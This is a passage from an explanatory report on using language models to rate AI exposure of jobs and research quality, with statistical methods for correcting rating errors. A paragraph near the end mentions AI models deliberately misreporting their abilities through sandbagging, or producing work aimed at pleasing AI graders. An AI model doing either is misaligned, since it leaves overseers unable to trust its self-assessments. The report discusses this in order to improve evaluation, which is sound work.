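The civil service comparison is better evidence on whether the models' scores are too high, because the models there rated tasks slightly lower than the AI specialists did. They could have overrated AI only if the specialists overrated it slightly more.

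## Laboratories and agencies that use model ratings of AI

Government agencies and AI companies publish figures that depend on models' ratings of AI. An economist sometimes examines a rating before anyone acts on it, but other ratings go directly into a headline figure.

### Official exposure categories in the United States

In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the country's official employment projections, sorted occupations into four categories of AI exposure, from low to very high. TechInformed reports that the top category contains 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives. This is about a quarter of the roughly 800 occupations in the projections.

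The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined five outside sources to group jobs by their exposure to AI, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). The BLS did not ask a model to rate the jobs itself, but four of the sources rely on language models. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied ratings for two measures of what AI could do in each job. Two other sources record what people do with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, and language models sorted those conversations by type of work. The BLS combined the sources using medians and formed the categories with a clustering method. A median limits the influence of one odd source, but it gives little protection against an error that most of the sources share.

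The categories avoid one large weakness of model ratings because they only place occupations relative to one another, so they would stay the same if every source doubled its scores. This was a sensible choice, since the nine models in the British study disagreed far more about the level of exposure than about the order of jobs. But "very high" exposure may not be high in absolute terms, as the BLS warns. The line between high and very high is probably less reliable than the line between low and high, because models are worse at ranking office jobs than at separating them from manual ones.

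A bigger problem is that the measures of what AI could do are dated. They assume systems available no later than mid-2023, and most of the five sources leave out image and video generation. An occupation that became exposed only once AI could operate ordinary software might therefore be in too low a category.

Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics use exposure estimates to choose which tasks and occupations to research first, according to the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. A bureau presentation shows that they began with the 2021 scores by Felten and colleagues and later switched to those by Eloundou and colleagues. They adjust a projection only if they find convincing evidence. If a model overrates an occupation's exposure, the main effect is some wasted research. If it underrates the exposure, staff may never look into the occupation, and the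 projection may simply continue past trends.

Staff research also explains how two occupations in the same category can have different prospects. For example, the BLS expects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5% by 2035 and employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4%. Other users of the categories may not do this research. California's Employment Development Department says it is combining state employment data with measures like these to monitor the labour market and help residents adapt.

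The Maryland State Innovation Team publishes a file of tasks, each with an exposure score from 1 to 5 generated directly by Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT. The file's description does not name a version of either model or mention any comparison with human ratings. Anyone counting highly exposed jobs in Maryland would need both pieces of information, because such counts vary greatly between models. But the description directs users to the code and the prompt, so other researchers could repeat the ratings with another model and see how much they change.

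### The UK skills classification

The developers of the UK Standard Skills Classification ran into a problem that also affects exposure ratings, although the classification does not rate AI. Skills England, a government agency, published the classification in April 2026 to give employers, colleges and training providers a common language for skills (*Executive summary, introduction and acknowledgements*, 2026). The developers used language models to estimate how important each skill is to each occupation. A wrong estimate could, for example, lead a college to teach a skill that few employers need.

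The prototype gave each pairing of a skill and an occupation a single importance score. *Appendix B* (2026), which sets out the methodology, reports that prompts asking for such a score produced significantly different scores when the developers repeated them on the same data, even with GPT-5.4, one of the newest models available to them.

Some of the inconsistency probably came from the question, which could be read in two ways. Suppose 10% of application developers need the programming language Scala, and its importance is 90 out of 100 for them and 0 for the rest. A model could reasonably score Scala at 90, for the developers who use it, or at 9, the average across all developers. It might give one score on one run and the other on the next.

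The developers therefore split the question in two. The model first estimates the probability that a job in the occupation requires the skill, and then how important the skill is when the job requires it. The new scores were significantly more consistent and correlated better with a sample of independent evaluations, which suggests that validity improved along with reliability. The developers then used GPT-5.4 to regenerate all the main mappings between skills and occupations.

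The exposure rubric has a similar flaw, because one label covers quality, time saved and the need for extra software. Asking about each separately might reduce the disagreement between models. They disagreed much less on the reinforcement-learning index, which has eight separate ratings.

### Anthropic's ratings of its own progress

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models and published it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

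Anthropic published this estimate to inform the public and governments while its chief executive was calling for slower AI development. An overestimate could strengthen the case for restrictions that are not yet needed, and an underestimate could cause people to miss the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development.

The meaning of "led" matters as much as the accuracy of the rater. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts the word in quotation marks. If a researcher proposes an experiment, Claude designs and runs it, and the researcher decides what to try next, two careful people could disagree about who led the work. A useful test of the rater would compare its answers with those of several people who saw the same records, and report how often those people agreed with one another.

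If the same rater assessed both months, a constant tendency to give Claude too much credit cannot explain the rise to 26%, because it would also have inflated the February figure, which was low. For example, a rater that wrongly credited Claude with leading 10% of the work that people had led would have reported about 10% for February even if Claude had led nothing. A growing error could explain the rise. By August, more projects may have been joint efforts with no clear leader, and a rater that tends to classify such projects as led by Claude would have made more mistakes.

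The 26% is consistent with another Anthropic estimate. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If the work Claude led took no human time, and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. This is a weak check, because any share below 50% would pass it, and both estimates come from the same company.

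Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement more directly, by comparing its choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives scores of 51% for November 2025 and 64% for April 2026. The article says the test was whether Claude could pick a *better* step than the researcher, but then describes the 51% as how often Claude *matched* the researcher's judgement. Claude outperformed the researchers if the 64% is how often its step was better, but it may still have been worse than them if the 64% is how often it matched their judgement.

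Claude also rates its own work in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymised conversations, including how complex the task was and how successful Claude had been. It then used the success ratings to estimate what share of each occupation's work Claude can do. The estimated share was large for data entry keyers and database architects, among others.

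The index reports that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. This is plausible, and tests of AI on long tasks show the same pattern. But if Claude estimated both the human time and its own success, an error in one could affect the other. For example, a long and confused conversation might lead Claude to rate the task as hard and its own work as a failure. A transcript ends when the user stops typing, so it often doesn't show whether the user kept the answer or spent an hour correcting it. This also affects any estimate of time saved based only on conversations. Recorded working times would be a much better check than a second model's rating of the same transcript.

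### Choosing between research proposals

A laboratory that wants AI to take over more of its research also needs to know whether models can tell good ideas from bad ones. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, using proposals for AI safety research. The work came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme, and two of the three researchers are at Anthropic.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four researchers scored each one. They then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred. Because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every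 pair, a judge's preference for its own writing should not favour either one.

The researchers found the task hard too. Baig and colleagues report that before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement on the strongly confident judgments was 68%. On the final 92 pairs it was an estimated 77%, partly because these were the clearest cases. A more common measure of agreement gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

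The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, but this could be mostly luck. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.2 percentage points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would typically score about 60%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, which is harder to attribute to chance.

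Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The test has only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is too large to rank the models reliably.

Some of the models' errors came from misunderstanding what the researchers wanted. When both proposals answered the same research question, the models often focused on how well each one answered it, although the rubric told raters not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same version of the test, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, compared with the nine expected from guessing. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals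 swapped places.

A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote relatively little reasoning and could not search the web. The test therefore measures quick reactions to a proposal more than the judgement a researcher or a model might reach after a day's reading.

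### Predicting the results of experiments

The models may have done poorly partly because nobody can look up which of two safety proposals is better. That is a matter of opinion, at least until someone carries out both. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) chose a task with a firmer answer in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and asked which had performed better on most of the original paper's benchmarks.

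Without special training, GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% of pairs, and other leading models of the time did about as badly. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it summaries of related papers. It was then right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each including at least one method published after the model's training data ended.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models' results as no better than guessing, which slightly understates them. A prediction counted as wrong unless the model gave the same answer with the methods in both orders, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored only 25%. The untrained models were inconsistent, uninformed, or both, and one overall score can't show which.

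Wen and colleagues also compared the trained system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language models. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority choice was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The system was right on 29 (64.4%), only seven more. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raises the researchers' score to 60.0%. The comparison is good evidence that experts find the task hard, but much weaker evidence of how far ahead the system is.

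*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar results with a much smaller model. Training on results from public leaderboards raised the model's accuracy from no more than 30% to 77.1%. GPT-5 reached 61.1% without this training.

| Test | What settles the answer | Without special training | After training |
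|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | A confident researcher's scores | 60% (best of 19 models) | – |
| Wen and colleagues | Results on several benchmarks | 51.9% (GPT-4.1) | 77% |
| Mule and colleagues | Results on one leaderboard | 61.1% (GPT-5) | 77.1% |

The percentages come from different questions and scoring rules, so small differences between rows mean little. But models without special training did poorly on all three tests, whether or not an experiment could settle the answer. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, also found that leading models were bad at predicting how quickly papers gather citations, which is easy to check.

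Checkable outcomes therefore don't seem to make research much easier for a model to judge, but they do make it much easier to train a model to judge it, because past experiments supply thousands of correct answers. Safety proposals have no similar record of correct answers. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, some models improved and others didn't. The models often learned which techniques particular researchers liked instead of what makes a proposal good.

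The human results also need careful reading, because the 77% in the proposal test measures agreement, while the 48.9% in the prediction test measures accuracy. In the study by Wen and colleagues, individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but the majority was right only about half the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time, so the researchers agreed only a little more than chance. The safety researchers' preferences in the proposal test may be better founded, but nobody has carried out the proposals to check. A model that scored 77% on that test would have shown a useful ability to imitate experienced researchers, but this wouldn't show that it can pick the research that will succeed.

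### Arguments for and against using models as raters

The strongest practical argument for model ratings is that human ratings take so much time. The safety researchers needed about 90 hours of individual scoring and discussion to produce 92 usable pairs, or roughly an hour per pair. In the study by Wen and colleagues, five experts together spent about 45 minutes on each pair. At that rate, judging all 1,585 test pairs would have taken about 1,200 hours, which helps explain why the human comparison covered only 45 of them. Small human samples leave wide margins of error, and paying for more people does not guarantee that they will agree.

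Model ratings are also easier to repeat than human ratings. When the UK developers found that their importance scores were unstable, they could change the question and score everything again. People on a panel might not be available for a second round, and would remember some of their earlier answers. An outsider who has the prompt, the data and the exact version of the model can also rerun the ratings and see how changing one word affects them, which isn't possible with an expert's private reasoning.

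These advantages are smaller when a company rates its own progress. Outsiders can look up most of the sources the BLS lists, but not the internal records behind Anthropic's 26%. A high figure also helps Anthropic advertise Claude's abilities and supports its chief executive's case for slowing down, while a low one could reassure regulators, so it's hard to say which way the company's interests might bias the estimate.

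Shared bias is a separate problem that could affect an honest company just as badly. If Claude misunderstands which parts of a research project are difficult, it may do those parts poorly and then fail to notice when it rates the work. Using another company's model as the rater would remove some of the conflict of interest, but that model might make the same mistake. A model might also deliberately misreport its abilities. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* of both sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and work aimed at pleasing AI graders.

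Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk assessors, so that they can monitor measures such as the share of research that Claude leads. The evaluators could measure how often Claude's ratings are wrong, and in which direction, by reading a random sample of the work and deciding for themselves who led it before seeing Claude's answers. If they only rerun Claude's ratings, they will check the arithmetic but reproduce any bias.

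## Statistical corrections for errors in model ratings

People who check a random sample of a model's ratings can use the errors they find to estimate how often the model is wrong. They can also use those errors to correct the figure calculated from all the ratings, including those nobody checked.

### Correcting an average with a random sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. For an average, such as the share of tasks that are exposed, the estimate is:

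corrected average = model's average over all tasks + average of (human label − model label) in the labelled sample

Suppose a model marks 40% of 10,000 tasks as exposed, and people then label a random sample of 200 of them. The table compares the model's labels with the people's labels for those 200 tasks.

| | People: exposed | People: not exposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: exposed | 26% | 14% | 40% |
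| Model: not exposed | 4% | 56% | 60% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The average difference between the human and model labels is 0.04 − 0.14, or −0.10, so the corrected estimate is 0.40 − 0.10, or 30%. The difference is −1 for 14% of tasks, +1 for 4% and 0 for the rest, which gives it a variance of 0.18 − 0.10² = 0.17. The model's labels have a variance of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. Treating the 10,000 tasks as a sample from a longer list, the standard error is:

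√(0.17 / 200 + 0.24 / 10,000) ≈ 0.030

The 200 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 30%, with a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200), or about 0.032. The correction removes the bias from the model's 10,000 labels, but those labels add only as much precision as 40 more human labels would. That gain is small for a model that agrees with people on 82% of tasks, about as often as GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on zeta.

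The small gain comes from detecting an unusual sample. If the model had marked 43% of the 200 tasks as exposed but only 40% of the full list, the sample would probably contain too many exposed tasks, and the corrected estimate would fall from 30% to 27%. With a weak rater, that adjustment is too large, because much of the three-point difference may be the model's own error. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives the model's labels a weight that depends on how useful they are:

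corrected average = human average in the sample + weight × (model's average over all tasks − model's average in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. In the example the best weight is about 0.57, which lowers the standard error to 0.025. The next table shows how the gain grows as the model and people agree more, with the model still marking 40% of tasks and people 30%.

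| Agreement | Marked by the model alone | Marked by people alone | Standard error, original | Standard error, weighted | Human labels needed for the weighted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.038 | 0.030 | about 230 |
| 82% | 14% | 4% | 0.030 | 0.025 | about 320 |
| 86% | 12% | 2% | 0.026 | 0.023 | about 400 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.022 | 0.020 | about 540 |

At 70% agreement, the original method does worse than the human labels alone (0.038 against 0.032). At 90%, adding the model's labels helps more than adding 300 human ones. The model overstates exposure by ten points in every row, so a large bias does not prevent a precise correction. Errors in both directions are more damaging than errors in one direction.

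Angelopoulos and colleagues' method requires no assumptions about how the model works, but the sample that people label must be random. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tested what happens when it is not, using three psychology experiments and deliberately unrepresentative groups of human participants. On average, estimates that combined the model's predictions with the human answers had larger errors than estimates from the human answers alone, however many human answers the researchers used. An exposure study that asks volunteers to label whichever tasks they like would run the same risk.

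### Giving some tasks a higher chance of review

A researcher may want people to review more of the tasks on which models disagree. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method that permits this, called design-based supervised learning. The researcher must set each task's chance of review in advance, and no task can have a chance of zero. A small statistical model then predicts the human label from the language model's label and other information about the task. For each task that people review:

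corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of review

Unreviewed tasks keep the prediction as their corrected label. In the example, people agreed with 65% of the model's "exposed" labels, so the prediction for a task with that label is 0.65, and every task had a 2% chance of review. If a person labels such a task as not exposed, its corrected label is 0.65 − 0.65 / 0.02, or −31.85. If the person agrees with the model, the corrected label is 18.15. Neither number is a meaningful rating of that task, but each reviewed task represents 50 tasks, and the errors cancel out in a large enough analysis. The method corrects averages and relationships, so it can't determine whether a particular task is exposed.

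*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four sets of texts. Both methods usually came closer than the expert labels alone to the result that expert labels for every text would have given. Design-based supervised learning was generally more accurate, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than the expert labels alone, and the researchers could not find out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, so the 200 in the example are close to the minimum.

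### Correcting a model judge's scores

The same problem affects the scores that model judges give. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct them with a formula from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects:

true share correct = (share the judge accepts + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

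The formula also works for exposure labels. In the example, the model labeled as exposed 26 of every 30 tasks that people called exposed, a sensitivity of 0.867, and labeled as not exposed 56 of every 70 that people called not exposed, a specificity of 0.80. The corrected share is (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.667, or 30%, as before.

The methods give different answers when the researcher reuses the correction on new material. Suppose the model marks 60% of a second, unlabeled list of tasks as exposed. Subtracting the old ten-point difference gives 50%, while Lee and colleagues' formula gives 0.40 / 0.667, or 60%. If the model's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, 60% is right, because a list with more exposed tasks has fewer unexposed ones for the model to mark by mistake.

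This flexibility makes the estimate less precise. On the original list, the formula has a standard error of about 0.041, compared with 0.032 from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues' results imply that a judge equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers must be right more than 85% of the time for their correction to improve on the human labels alone, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 Mini was on an easier benchmark. Lee and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a judge's score correct it and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the human sample. For six models on Chatbot Arena, these intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

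A judge's sensitivity and specificity can also depend on which model's answers it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this using the formula's denominator, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3's. Dividing by 0.09 turns an error of one percentage point into one of about eleven.

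In the biology test, applying the same correction to both models produced a confident but wrong finding that the better model was worse. People therefore need to label some answers from each model being compared, and Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model. A very low J is a reason to distrust any corrected score.

### Ratings in regressions

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) sets out when economists can use a model's output. To forecast an outcome, they need a model that was not trained on the data used to test the forecast. For example, a 2026 model asked to predict which jobs shrank in 2024 may have been trained on reports of what happened. To measure something, they need either a model that reproduces the human measurement exactly or human measurements of a random sample.

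When researchers use model ratings to compare how exposed different kinds of jobs are, the rating is the outcome. The estimated difference between groups then equals the true difference plus the difference in the model's average error. In the earlier example, these errors made clerical and technical tasks appear to differ by 20 points when they were equally exposed. To correct for this, researchers can estimate how the errors differ between groups in the human sample and subtract that difference from the main result.

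Ludwig and colleagues tested this on bills in the US Congress that trained annotators had already labelled by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, had a model label them all, and used the human labels for only 250. The corrected estimates were right on average, and always more precise than those from the 250 human labels alone. As few as 125 human labels gave similar results. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues' test needed more, probably because it used four variables at once, whereas each analysis here related a topic to one variable.

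Labour-market studies more often use exposure as the explanatory variable, to test whether exposed occupations lost jobs. Researchers using model ratings cannot safely assume that the true effect is at least as large as the estimate. That assumption relies on the errors in exposure being purely random, which would shrink the estimate towards zero, but the errors in model ratings may be related to other influences on employment. Suppose each extra 0.10 of true exposure lowers employment by one percentage point. Suppose also that employment in jobs that people can do from home rises by eight points for reasons unrelated to AI, and that the model overrates the exposure of those jobs by 0.30.

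| Occupation | True exposure | Model's rating | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| On site, low exposure | 0.20 | 0.20 | −2% |
| From home, low exposure | 0.20 | 0.50 | +6% |
| On site, high exposure | 0.60 | 0.60 | −6% |
| From home, high exposure | 0.60 | 0.90 | +2% |

A regression on true exposure gives the correct estimate, a fall of one point for each 0.10 of exposure, but a regression on the model's ratings gives a rise of 0.32 points. Controlling for remote work would fix this example, but in real data it also removes most of the agreement between models, as the British analysis of job adverts showed.

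A sample of human ratings can correct these errors too, but it needs to be much larger. The original version of design-based supervised learning does not cover ratings used as an explanatory variable, and methods that do would need human scores for whole occupations. O\*NET has about 20 tasks per occupation, so a random sample of 200 tasks would mostly include only one task from any given occupation. Scoring every task in 200 occupations would take about 4,000 labels, even with one person rating each task.

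### Using several models instead of human labels

Researchers without human labels can at least show how much a result depends on the model. Henseke and colleagues run each analysis once per model and combine the results with a formula that Donald Rubin developed for missing data. For m models:

total variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/m) × variance between the models' estimates

Suppose ratings from three models put the effect of exposure on pay at −0.02, −0.05 and −0.08, each with a standard error of 0.02. The average is −0.05. The sampling variance is 0.02² = 0.0004, and the variance between the estimates is 0.0009. The total variance is therefore 0.0004 + 4/3 × 0.0009 = 0.0016, which gives a standard error of 0.04. The average is not statistically significant with this standard error, though it would have been with 0.02. Disagreement between models accounts for three quarters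 of the total variance.

Rubin's formula gives reliable intervals for missing data when the researcher fills each gap several times with random draws from the plausible values, but a panel of models is not a random draw. If the researcher in this example had picked three similar models that all gave −0.05, the standard error would have been 0.02. Henseke and colleagues therefore call their use of the formula a heuristic, with no guarantee that a 95% interval contains the truth 95% of the time, and report every model's estimate alongside the combined result. Like averaging, the formula does not account for any bias that all the models share.

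Other methods use agreement between models to estimate and remove their errors. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* uses one Claude model's occupation scores as an instrument for another's, so the wage analysis relies only on what the two sets of scores have in common. This corrects the shrinkage if the models' errors are random and unrelated. The paper cites the strong relationship between the scores (F = 111,917) as evidence that the errors meet this condition, but scores that shared the same errors would also be strongly related. If shared errors had half the variance of true exposure and were unrelated to wages, the method would recover only two thirds (1 / 1.5) of the true effect. Ludwig and colleagues reject such methods because models train on overlapping text, which makes their errors related.

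Ogut and Yin use five exposure measures, four of them from language models, and allow for the scale to be stretched differently in each. They estimate an employment coefficient of −0.239. The margin for differences in stretching is only 1.23% of that figure, and it doesn't include ordinary sampling error or any bias that the measures share.

### When the human labels are wrong

All the corrections based on human labels estimate what the labellers would have said about every task, so they replace the model's errors with any the labellers make. Suppose people label 30% of tasks as exposed, but AI could halve the time needed for only 20%. The corrected estimate would still be 30%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 36%, which excludes the true value.

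*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes a partial remedy with two stages of review. Ordinary annotators label a random sample, and experts decide the right labels for a random part of it. The method uses the experts' decisions to correct the annotators' labels, then uses those corrected labels to correct the model's. In the paper's tests, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using the experts' decisions alone, as long as the annotators' labels were informative.

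The experts can spend more of their time on disputed cases, but they must also review some cases where the annotators agree. Eloundou and colleagues rechecked only disputed labels, which would not have been enough for a statistical correction.

Even this method estimates only what the experts would decide. Ludwig and colleagues therefore advise researchers to ask whether they would trust the results of any procedure, however expensive. For exposure, one such procedure, at least in principle, is to time workers on a random sample of tasks with and without a current AI system and check the quality of their work. A few hundred such trials could correct thousands of cheaper labels.

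### Recommended practice

Until such trials exist, researchers who mainly need to compare occupations should use rankings, as Henseke and colleagues do. Rankings can't show how many jobs are exposed, so anyone who publishes a count should support it with a random sample of human ratings.

Researchers should also choose the model before they see the results, and record its exact version, the prompt and the settings. Yin and colleagues warn about changing raters, and a model with downloadable weights is safer in this respect because no company can withdraw it. If researchers can't use such a model, they could rate the same tasks with the old and new versions before the old one is withdrawn, to see how much of the change in ratings comes from the switch.

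A study that uses several models as raters should publish the result from each one, because an average can hide results with opposite signs, and a researcher who reports only one model can choose the most striking result. Correcting every model's results with the same random sample of human ratings makes the choice of model less important, because the corrected results all estimate the same quantity. Large remaining differences suggest that the sample is too small or the correction has gone wrong.

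The human labels used for the correction go out of date as AI improves. Suppose people labelled 30% of tasks as exposed in 2023 and the true share has since risen to 45%. A 2026 model that correctly marks 45% would appear to overstate exposure by 15 percentage points against the old labels, and the correction would lower its estimate to 30%. Researchers who update the model therefore need to update the human labels too, and tell the labellers which AI system to assume.
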